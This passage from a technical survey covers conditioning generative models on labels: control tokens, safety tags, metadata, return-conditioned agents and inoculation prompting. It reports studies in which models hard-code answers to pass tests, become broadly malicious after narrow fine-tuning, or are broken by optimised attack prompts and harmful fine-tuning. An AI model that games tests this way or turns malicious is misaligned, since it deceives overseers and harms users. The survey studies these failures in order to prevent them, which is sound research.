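A copy of a model can also act as its teacher if the copy is given extra information, such as feedback on how to solve the problem. This information makes the teacher more certain, and the student learns to match that certainty without having the information. If the teacher is then updated to match the student, each loss of entropy carries over to the next round. In experiments on chemistry questions, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* found that entropy collapsed with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. Using a divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL, with a teacher that followed the student slowly, prevented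 the collapse. As long as entropy didn't collapse, different settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

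## Can a model learn from bad examples without imitating them?

Filtering out bad text also discards the other things a model could learn from it, such as grammar, facts and what bad text looks like. Conditional training keeps the bad text and the ordinary loss, −log p, but labels each piece of text as good or bad. The model learns to produce both kinds, and the user requests good text with the label.

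### Labelling text before training on it

The version that Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested has four steps:

1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences of prose or lines of code.
2. Score each segment with an automatic check, such as a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic.
3. Put a control token, a special symbol that states an attribute, in front of the segment. The token is "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" otherwise.
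4. Train on the labelled text by ordinary likelihood.

To generate text, the software starts with the "good" token and lets the model continue. It also sets the probability of the "bad" token to zero, because the model could otherwise switch to bad text partway through. About 1% of training sentences had no token, so that the model could also handle unlabelled text. Labelling whole documents worked much less well than labelling segments, probably because one insult in a long article is weak evidence about its other sentences.

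### What the "good" label selects

By Bayes' rule, the text that follows "good" has the distribution

P(x | good) = P(x) · P(good | x) / P(good),

where P(x) is the distribution of the training text and P(good | x) is the probability that the labeller marks x as good. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this as Bayesian inference, with internet text as the prior and the label as evidence about what people want.

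The formula is the weighted target from the discussion of filtering, with P(good | x) as the weight. If the labels are always right, every weight is 1 or 0, and the result is the filtered distribution. Conditional training therefore has the same target distribution for good text as a filter that uses the same labels. Any advantage over filtering has to come from sharing parameters between good and bad text, which lets a network with limited data produce better good text by also training on bad text.

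Keeping the bad text has drawbacks too. The model uses some of its capacity on text nobody wants, and anyone who can choose the control token can use it to request bad text. That would be serious for hazardous knowledge of the kind O'Brien and colleagues filtered out.

Labelling errors set a limit on reliability. Suppose 10% of the text is bad, and the labeller marks 20% of the bad text and 95% of the good text as "good". The share of bad text behind the "good" label is then

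0.10 · 0.20 / (0.10 · 0.20 + 0.90 · 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875, or about 2.3%.

A perfect model would produce bad text at this rate when asked for "good". The calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of bad text to good text. The label "good" multiplies these odds by 0.20/0.95, an almost fivefold reduction whatever their starting value. If a prompt comes from a context where 90% of the text is bad, and the labeller's error rates are the same there, 65% of the text labelled "good" is still bad. A hostile prompt can therefore undo much of the benefit even if the model is perfect.

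### Control codes in 2019

Small text generators had used such labels since at least 2017, but the best-known early example is *CTRL* (2019), by Keskar, McCann and colleagues. They put one of around 50 control codes at the start of each raw text and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on the result, so that it learned P(x | code) instead of P(x).

With the code for reviews, a user could come close to asking for "good" text. For a comparison, *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) combined this code with a high rating to get positive text and with a low rating to get negative text. But a high rating makes a review favourable, not well written. The researchers also found no codes for two of the seven topics they wanted, the military and space. A user can ask only for attributes that the developers labelled before training.

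### The 2023 comparison

Korbak and colleagues used automatic scores instead of human-made categories, and compared conditional training with other ways to use those scores. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. Both the models and the dataset are tiny by current standards, so the study matters mainly as the first systematic comparison of these methods.

The team tested five alternatives to plain likelihood training on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP 8 style guide.

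| Method | Treatment of low-scoring text | Unwanted content | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Labels it "bad" | Least on two tasks, second least on code style | Close to plain training, except on programming problems |
| Filtering | Drops the whole document | Least on code style, second least on the others | Largest loss on personal information and code style |
| Unlikelihood | Makes each of its tokens less likely | Large drop for toxicity, small drops elsewhere | Very low on the toxicity task |
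| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Slight drop | Clear loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight if it scores below the model's own forecast | Slight drop | Clear loss |

To measure toxicity, the team drew 4,096 samples from each model at a temperature of 0.7. The average score, which is the classifier's estimated probability that a text is toxic, fell from 0.0141 with plain training to 0.0011 with conditional training. The score was still falling when training ended. But the same classifier labelled the training data and judged the samples, so its mistakes wouldn't show up in this thirteenfold reduction.

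The settings help explain why some methods did worse. Reward-weighted regression used the weight exp(R/β), where R is a segment's score. For toxicity, R ranged from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still had a weight of 0.37. For the other two tasks, R was minus the number of violations per character and β was 10, so the weight was almost never below 0.9 and the target barely changed. Unlikelihood training had a similar problem with code style, where the coefficient of its penalty on bad text was only 0.01, compared with 1 for the other two tasks. It also lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, including harmless words such as "the", which may be why it damaged the toxicity model. The team chose these settings by a search, so stronger ones presumably had drawbacks.

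Filtering was a strong competitor even though the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It scored whole documents, so it discarded good sentences along with bad ones, and it repeated the remaining documents to fill the training budget. Conditional training scored each sentence or line separately. Some of its advantage may come from this finer scoring rather than from keeping the bad text.

To measure general ability, the team estimated the forward KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, and gave the models standard tests. Conditional training slightly beat plain training at predicting the last word of a passage, and nearly matched it on a set of language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. On programming problems, all the alternatives compared less well with plain training. Only filtering matched its pass@100, and conditional training did no better than filtering or either weighting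 method.

The team also used another language model to search for prompts that bring out bad behavior. Over ten rounds, it wrote new prompts that imitated the ones that had worked best. Conditional training stayed up to ten times better than plain training on toxicity and personal information. But the scores for every method kept getting worse from round to round with no sign of levelling off, as one would expect from the calculation with odds.

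Conditional training produced somewhat less diverse text than plain training. The entropy of the words across 2,048 samples was lower, although individual samples were about equally repetitive. The study doesn't show how much of this loss matters. Names, addresses and phone numbers take many different forms, so a model that stops producing them loses entropy even if its acceptable text is as varied as before.

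### Labels from the start or only at the end?

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether labels could wait until after ordinary pretraining. They took models that had completed 50% or 90% of plain training and switched to conditional training for the remaining tokens. On personal information, the results were:

| Conditional training on | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion tokens | 0.0013 |
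| The last 1.6 billion tokens | 0.0018 |
| The last 330 million tokens | 0.0023 |

The paper gives the last number as 3.3 billion tokens, which must be a misprint, since that is the size of the whole training set. The thesis repeats the error. The number is 300 million in the description of the experiment and 330 million in the figures. The paper also describes labelling from the start as two to three times as effective as the shortest run, but the ratio of these scores is about 1.8.

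Starting early still worked better, and it helped even more against hostile prompts. On personal information, the fully conditional model needed ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a fine-tuned model had after one. However, the models differed in how much labelled text they saw as well as when they saw it. The models that started late also had to learn two new tokens, which made them worse for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shortest run. The experiment shows that a lot of labelled text works better than a little, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

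### Web addresses as labels

Scoring every sentence takes extra computation, but web pages already come with a label, their address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) puts each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The model learns what each site's text is like without being told which sites are good, and the user can then ask for text from a suitable site.

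Their method, MeCo, trains on documents accompanied by their domain names for the first 90% of training and on plain text for the last 10%. The loss covers the document but not the name. The plain phase matters because a model trained only with names scored 28.8% on one set of difficult science questions when the names were missing, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training.

For a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens, MeCo raised the average score on ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Perplexity did not improve, and the team ran each experiment only once. Replacing the domain names with meaningless codes also worked, which suggests that the names help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

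The names also worked as control tokens. On commonsense questions without examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% with no name, 60.9% with a trivia site's name and 53.6% with 4chan's. Invented names such as factquizmaster.com helped too. Putting en.wikipedia.org in front made the model's text several times less toxic than an ordinary model's text with no name. It also made the ordinary model's text less toxic, but by a smaller amount, because a web address provides information even when a model wasn't trained with addresses as labels.

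*URLs Help, Topics Guide* by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested which labels are useful. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, leaving a random 10% of documents unlabelled throughout. The table shows average scores on nine tests. In the last column, the prompt also included a suitable label, such as the highest quality score.

| Label in training | No examples in prompt | Five examples | Five examples and a label |
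|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 | – |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Quality score, 0 to 5 | 45.8 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 | – |

Only full web addresses made training faster, and they improved scores only when the prompt included examples. With five examples, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because their data, models and test software differed.

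Of these labels, the quality score is the closest to "good", but asking for the highest score raised the result only to 47.0, from 46.7 with ordinary training. One likely reason is that the corpus had already been filtered for educational quality, so the remaining documents differed less in quality. Topic labels didn't speed up training either, but they helped steer what the model wrote about.

### Why labels can hurt

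Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues used artificial languages to find out why prompt length matters (*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, 2025). Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, which differed in which of two sets of rules they used at each of five levels. For half of the training sentences, a label revealed the choices at the first one, three or five levels. The models then completed unlabelled sentences, and the table shows the percentage of completions that were grammatical.

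| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Detailed labels ruined performance on the shortest prompts, though some labels helped slightly on longer ones. The average loss on unlabelled text was about the same for all four models, so it did not reveal the problem.

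To continue an unlabelled prompt, a model has to combine two skills:

Q(next token | prompt) = Σ Q(source | prompt) · Q(next token | prompt, source), with the sum over all sources.

Labels make the second skill easier to learn but give the model less practice at the first, working out the source. Higuchi and colleagues checked this by trying to read the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, they did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five levels. By 50 tokens, most of the difference had disappeared.

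Examples in the prompt make the source easier to infer, which explains why they helped Fan and colleagues' model. The problem is less serious for a "good" token, because the software supplies that token every time. It matters when developers use labels to speed up training and then expect the model to work without them.

### Tags for harmful text

A label can also help a model recognise bad text as it writes. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a special tag at random positions in unsafe documents, amounting to 5% of their length, and left safe documents untagged. They trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on these documents, along with rewritten versions of unsafe pages, dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and educational texts about why certain behaviour is wrong.

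Their decoding method, SafeBeam, is a form of beam search. At each step, it discards the half of the candidate texts that are most likely, according to the model, to be followed by the tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. This resembles the attribute-conditional search of Yoshida and colleagues, but it uses the model itself as the classifier instead of a separate one.

Comparing candidates is safer than relying on the tag's probability alone. In unsafe text with tags at 5% of positions, 100 tokens in a row have no tag only 0.6% of the time, so the absence of tags is evidence that the text is safe. If the words alone make a text 90% likely to be unsafe, a perfect model would lower that estimate to 5% after 100 tokens without a tag. SafeBeam still works because its candidates are equally long, so this effect doesn't change their order.

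The main test measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. After safety fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly all such requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which is harmless in itself but often weakens safety training.

| Pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
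| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Tags also added, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' success with filtering, because they tested whether a model knew specialised facts, while this test measured whether it refused harmful requests. A model that has never seen such requests may not learn to treat them differently from others.

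The success rate was still about 30% when tags were introduced only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they were included in pretraining. As in the 2023 study, the two models also differed in how much tagged text they saw. SafeBeam always returns the same answer to a prompt, so it gains reliability but loses all variety between samples.

Much of the same team tested when to add safety data in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the other safety data to the safe text from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary sampling, the models that got this data from 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. With SafeBeam, adding the data from the start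 worked best, probably because the model had more practice at predicting the tag. But against automatically optimised attack prompts, the later starts worked better with SafeBeam too.

These models were trained on different amounts of safety data, but those trained on the most didn't get the best results, so timing probably matters apart from amount. Early safety data also didn't reduce general ability. The average score was 37.2% with safety data from the start and 36.1% with none. Sam and colleagues found that safe and unsafe text were easiest to tell apart in the activations of models trained with tags from the start. That fits the earlier experiment with 4chan posts, in which a model trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly.

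### Verdicts after each passage

SafeLM's tags can appear before the harmful words they refer to, and they have little effect without SafeBeam. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, instead placed a verdict after each passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text. They used a small safety classifier to label each passage "safe" or "unsafe", and included the type of harm if it was unsafe. After an unsafe verdict, they inserted the token that ends a text, so the model learned to stop there. The fine-tuning data had the same format, with a verdict on the user's request before the answer.

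In principle, a label before the text and a label after it carry the same information, since

P(label) · P(x | label) = P(x) · P(label | x).

A model trained with the label before the text can write good text directly, while a model trained with the label after the text has to write something and then label it. The second model may therefore finish an unsafe passage before labeling it, and software would have to hold the passage back to keep the user from seeing it.

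The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% when verdicts appeared only in fine-tuning. The share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell slightly, from 97.8% to 94.9%. The model was also harder to attack with optimised prompts or by writing the first words of a compliant answer for it. This advantage held for models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

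Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmful requests with harmful answers. Attacks succeeded 7% of the time on the model with verdicts, over 75% of the time on SafeLM and an ordinary model, and over 60% of the time on SafeLM with SafeBeam. But they assumed that a company controls the model and can protect it in two ways. The company adds about 30 safety examples to the customer's data, which they did for every model, and it forces each answer to begin with a verdict, which was possible only with their model. Without either protection, attacks on their model succeeded 79.5% of the time, and even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from 0% to 20.8%. Verdicts therefore offer little protection for models whose weights anyone can download.

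An experiment with a small artificial world of drugs and their effects shows why removing harmful text may not be enough. Saying that a certain drug causes heart failure was acceptable, because it is a useful warning, but answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure was harmful. Models with 135 million parameters were trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements.

| Pretraining data | Success when the attacker starts the answer | Success after harmless fine-tuning |
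|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filtered model could work out harmful answers by reversing the warnings. Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero, but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. With verdicts, accuracy was 75.0%. The world is a hard case for filtering because it is built so that every harmful fact follows from a harmless one. The results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that real hazardous knowledge is often harder to reconstruct.

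### Labelling flawed images

Developers of image generators face the same choice between dropping and labelling. Many images on the web are small, and enlarging them for training teaches a model to produce blurry pictures. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) calculated in *SDXL* that dropping every image smaller than 256 by 256 pixels would remove 39% of their data. They kept these images and gave the model each image's original height and width as an extra input. A user who wants a sharp picture specifies a large original size.

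They compared the options on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at 512 by 512 pixels, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. Dropping the smaller images left only about 70,000 and gave a distance of 43.8. Keeping all the images without a size label gave 39.8, and adding the label gave 36.5. More than half of the improvement over filtering thus came from the extra data, and the rest came from the size label.

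Cropping causes a different flaw. Training software cuts images to a standard shape, so a model trained on the results may draw people with their heads cut off. The same team gave the model each crop's distance from the top left corner of the original image. Setting that distance to zero when generating an image usually produces a complete, centred subject.

Many captions also describe their image badly or not at all. Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Drop Your Samples!*, scored how well each caption matched its image and gave the model the score along with the caption. The model learned to rely less on captions with low scores, and users ask for the highest score when generating images. Sizes and crop positions are exact, but a caption score comes from another model, so that model's errors limit the result, as a toxicity classifier's errors do.

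## When does asking for a better output fail?

The sizes, tags and toxicity scores above describe the example itself. A label can also record what happened afterwards, such as how many points a player went on to score, and users then ask for a high number. Such a request can favor luck over skill, or go beyond anything in the data. The output also takes on whatever else the high-scoring examples have in common.

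### Asking for a high score

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent takes actions and collects rewards. Standard methods predict how much reward each action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed using the reward as an input instead. The method labels each past action with the reward that followed and the time it took, then trains a network to predict the action from the situation and the label. Any two moments define a label, so 1,000 steps of experience yield about half a million training examples.

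Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this with the type of network used for language models. Each step of a training sequence consists of the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come), the situation and the action. To use the model, they set the first return-to-go to the score they wanted, then subtracted each reward as the agent earned it.

"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" compares its method with filtering, which here means imitating only the best episodes. On eight data sets from simulated robots, where data were plentiful, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and imitating the best 10% averaged 56.7, compared with 39.5 for imitating everything (an expert scores 100). The experiments on Atari video games used only 1% of the available data, and filtering did badly. In Breakout, imitating the best 10% scored only 28.5,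 compared with 138.9 for imitating everything and 267.5 for the Decision Transformer. As with text, labels have the clearest advantage over filtering when good examples are scarce.

### The luck problem

Suppose action A always scores 5, while action B scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The data contain both equally often. Every episode that scored 10 used B, so a model asked for 10 always picks B, whose average score is 1. Imitating the data would average 3.

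More data can't fix this, because the fault is in the training target, which the model has learned correctly. As with the "good" label, Bayes' rule weights each action by its chance of producing exactly the requested score, whatever the action's average. Asking for 5 would select A, but the user would need to know already that 5 was the best dependable score.

Sometimes no request gets the best behavior from an agent. In an example adapted from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022), a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but only 10% of the actions in the data are good. Both actions therefore produce equally many successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so an agent asked for success picks each half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. That is better than the 18% success rate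 in the data but far below the 90% it would get by always choosing the good action.

With a yes-or-no outcome, asking for success can't do worse than imitation, because it weights each action by its success rate. It can do harm only when the score has several levels and an action that is poor on average occasionally reaches the top one.

### When the method is sound

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the agent's average return falls short of the request by at most

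ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where H is the number of steps and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The number ε is the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, and α is the share of episodes in the data that reached the requested return. The software must also lower the request as rewards come in. If nothing is random and the data contain the best possible return, asking for that return gives an optimal agent.

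Otherwise, the possible shortfall depends heavily on how rare accidents are compared with episodes that reach the requested score. For a single decision with ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.022 if 5% of episodes reached that score. If only one in 1,000 reached it, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee, because accidents could account for all of those episodes.

Text generation often avoids this failure. If a verifier's label depends only on the text, the same text always gets the same label. The label is partly luck when it also depends on something else, such as which person rated the answer.

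Coverage can fail even without randomness. Suppose the first choice in a 20-step task leads to one of two rooms. In the better room, the right action earns 1 point per step but appears in the data only 10% of the time. In the worse room, it earns half a point and appears half the time. In either room, one wrong action ends the scoring. Low and medium scores then come mostly from the worse room, so asking for one of those scores leads to that room. Only a request for more than 10 points rules out the worse room, and at most one episode in ten billion scores that high.

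Return-conditioned agents also can't, in general, join the first half of one episode to the second half of another. If every recorded trip from home takes a wrong turn at some junction, asking the agent for a high score at home fails, even if trips from elsewhere take the right turn there. Methods that estimate the value of each action step by step can combine these trips. In tests by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, such methods outperformed return-conditioning on most data sets, most clearly in mazes. Return-conditioning did well on a set of 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not optimal, and too few for some of the other methods to train stably.

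### Taking luck out of the label

One fix is to label each action with the average reward it leads to instead of the reward that happened to follow. Schmidhuber had already suggested this for random environments. In the first example, A gets the label 5 and B the label 1, so asking for the highest label selects A.

Averages are harder to compute when no two episodes are alike. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) trains one network to sort episodes into groups and a second to predict what the environment will do next. Training penalizes the first network if its groups help the second, since such groups would reveal luck, and rewards it if they help predict the agent's actions. Each episode's label is then its group's average return. The table compares the best results of three methods on tasks with chance events, where the highest possible average is 1.

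| Task | Requested return | Requested group average | Step-by-step values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 (simplified) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The paper is inconsistent about the return-conditioned agent's score in Connect Four, which its text puts at 0.2 at most, but the repair does better either way. In the game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, didn't improve the return-conditioned agent, which is what one would expect if luck is the problem. The repair needs a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

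### Asking for better than expected

Another repair labels each action with its advantage, the gain over the score expected beforehand. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used this to train a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6*. The method, called RECAP, has three steps:

1. Let the robot attempt the task, record whether each attempt succeeds, and let human operators step in to correct mistakes.
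2. Train a second network to predict how many steps remain until success, with failed attempts counting as very long.
3. Add the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if an action improved the forecast by more than a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. Train on everything, then ask for positive.

The forecast averages over luck later in the attempt, but luck in the moments just after an action still affects its label. The coarse label limits this effect. In the example with actions A and B, the expected score is 3. If every outcome above 3 counts as positive, A is always positive and B is positive one time in ten. Asking for the positive label then selects A 91% of the time, for an average score of 4.6. A threshold that only a score of 10 could pass would bring back the original problem. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a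 2026 study with 96 robots, used as a baseline a version of RECAP that labelled the top 30% of moments as positive.

Practice on the real robots more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a stricter test that required a T-shirt's collar to face up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

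These gains come from new data as well as from the label. To separate the two effects, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train models with advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions less weight, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both models completed far fewer folds per hour than the one trained with RECAP. This is good evidence that labelling works better than weighting, but it covers only one task, and the weighted model had been pretrained without advantage labels.

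### Requests beyond the data

If no episode reached the requested return, every action has a weight of zero, and the network's output depends on how it extrapolates. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, requested an expert's return from two kinds of network on nine data sets from simulated robots. The hardest case in the table is a running robot whose training episodes were mostly poor. An expert again scores about 100.

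| Network | Average | Average after repair | Hardest case | Hardest case after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 64.6 | 76.5 | −0.4 | 40.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 66.7 | 71.9 | 34.5 | 36.9 |

The Decision Transformer seems to remain stable under unfamiliar requests because it can ignore them. It receives the request and the situation as separate tokens, so it can attend to the situation alone. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the two into one token, its performance also collapsed for requests beyond the data. The original model's stability is therefore not evidence that it learned what a higher score would require.

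The repair gives more weight to episodes with high returns. For the feedforward network, it also takes the best 5% of episodes and randomly raises their return labels while keeping their actions. Requests for very high returns then lead the agent to imitate the best episodes instead of acting arbitrarily. Asking for a lower return also works, but the best request varied between data sets, and finding it requires testing the agent in its environment.

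Chen and colleagues found some extrapolation in the game Seaquest, where asking for a score above the best in the data produced higher scores. But the model's reported score there was only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, so it had plenty of room to improve.

A request seen in training can also lead the model into unfamiliar situations. *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset* (2026) reports that a driving agent asked to stay in the middle of the road did so on the first part of the track, where it was easy to stay close to the training data, but less well later. A "good" token avoids the problem of unseen requests because it is common in training, but it can't be used to request anything better than "good".

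### What else the label selects

A label selects everything that makes it more likely, including things that don't matter. Suppose half of all answers are correct and half are long, independently of each other, and raters favor length:

| Answer | Share rated "good" |
|---|---|
| Correct and long | 90% |
| Correct and short | 50% |
| Wrong and long | 40% |
| Wrong and short | 10% |

Asking a perfect model for "good" answers raises the share that are correct from 50% to 74%, but it also raises the share that are long from 50% to 68%. If the training labels included length, a user could ask for "good and short", and 83% of the answers would be correct. A good rating is stronger evidence of correctness among short answers because the rating can't be due to length.

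Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to restaurant reviews in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model to predict ratings from 0 to 4 on data where reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a 3 or 4 and all others had lower ratings. The model learned this shortcut, and its accuracy suffered on test data with the opposite pattern. They then added an instruction to the training prompts to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance, and left it out of the test. The best such instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named an irrelevant feature, such as food, worked much less well.

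### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting means requesting an unwanted trait in the prompt during fine-tuning, so that the model doesn't show the trait when the prompt is absent. Two teams published the method in October 2025 under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general questions in English, but still often in capitals.

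They also tried it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts sharply reduced this for three data sets. The models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, so the method limited the fault's spread but didn't remove it.

The proposed explanation is that the model has little left to learn when the prompt already produces the trait. The ordinary loss pushes up a training token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a prompt that raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.99 cuts the push towards Spanish about a hundredfold. This would explain why the prompt's meaning matters, whereas a control token can be an arbitrary symbol. A similar prompt that didn't mention the code's flaws did not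 work as an inoculation. In another test, a prompt naming "Alice" inoculated a smaller model against writing in capitals only after the model had been taught that Alice writes in capitals.

Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited a trait more strongly before training also suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. One exception was the base model Qwen-2-7B, which they trained on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. None of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they reduced cheating after training, and with two of the four the model wrote more correct programs than before. The method is also sensitive to wording. For a model trained to agree with users, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

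Strong prompts can be hard to find because models may refuse to misbehave. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that its prompts for bad advice often failed to produce any, and the 2026 study had to choose among ten rewordings to find a stronger prompt.

### Does the trait stay behind its prompt?

When every training example includes the inoculation prompt, likelihood training sets a target only for inputs with that prompt. The model's behaviour without that prompt, or with a similar one, depends on generalisation. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" made some inoculated models broadly misaligned, although it had never appeared in training and contains no instruction to be malicious.

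*Conditional misalignment* (2026) measured this with data that lead a model to identify as Adolf Hitler. The inoculation prompt asked for answers a famous 20th-century person might have given.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Identifies as Hitler, no prompt | 0% |
| Identifies as Hitler, inoculation prompt | 90% |
| Misaligned answers, no prompt | 2% (11% without inoculation) |
| Misaligned answers, some other prompts | up to 13% |

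A developer who tested this model only without a prompt would think inoculation had nearly solved the problem. In a model trained with a different inoculation prompt, even an instruction to be an "HHH" model (helpful, honest and harmless) increased misalignment.

A prompt's resemblance to the training prompt seems to matter more than its meaning. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a variant of inoculation prompting that leaves some examples without the prompt. Among prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, those with the same structure as the inoculation prompt produced it most in all three tests with harmful advice. In a test with capital letters, the training prompt scored 90.6 out of 100, while other direct requests for capitals averaged 14.0.

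*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) built its prompts around an invented token. When the model was later fine-tuned on risky advice, every prompt that resembled the training prompts increased misalignment. Prompts that negated the original or replaced the token with English synonyms often increased it too, though the size of the effect varied widely between training runs.

How much this matters depends on who writes the prompts. A company can block a special control token, but it can't easily block every English sentence that resembles an inoculation prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) therefore trains a new token to stand for the trait. When users typed the trait's English name, 12 to 32% of answers were misaligned if the model had been inoculated with an English label, but at most 8% were if it had been inoculated with the new token. When prompts contained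 no label, the trait appeared about equally often with both methods. In OLMo, one of the three model families, the new token also weakened a wanted habit, which survived in 15 to 49% of answers instead of about 50%.

Other remedies try to remove the trait instead of hiding it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training that teaches the inoculated model to answer the same way with the old prompt as without it. The neologism study compared its token with GRAFT, a method that deletes the trait. GRAFT leaked less, but in the other two model families, Qwen and Gemma, it also lost more of the behavior the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

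## What does strengthening the condition at sampling time do?

A model trained on labelled examples may follow a label only loosely. Guidance strengthens the label's influence during generation. At each step, it compares the model's predictions with and without the label and exaggerates the difference. According to *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024), almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models use guidance, because unguided images tend to be incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt. The drawback is that images made from the same prompt become more alike.

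### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise of varying strength to real images and train a network to predict the noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. With a suitable weighting of the noise levels, minimising this loss maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so diffusion training stays close to likelihood training.

The predicted noise also shows how to make a noisy image more probable. If x is a clean image plus noise of standard deviation σ, and ε(x) is the best prediction of that noise in units of σ, then

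∇ log p_σ(x) = −ε(x) / σ,

where p_σ is the density of images with this much noise and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient is known as the score. Generation starts from pure noise and follows the score in small steps while the noise level falls to zero. A deterministic sampler only follows the score. A stochastic one moves twice as far along it and adds a little fresh noise at every step. With exact scores, both reproduce the data distribution.

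### Extrapolating past the condition

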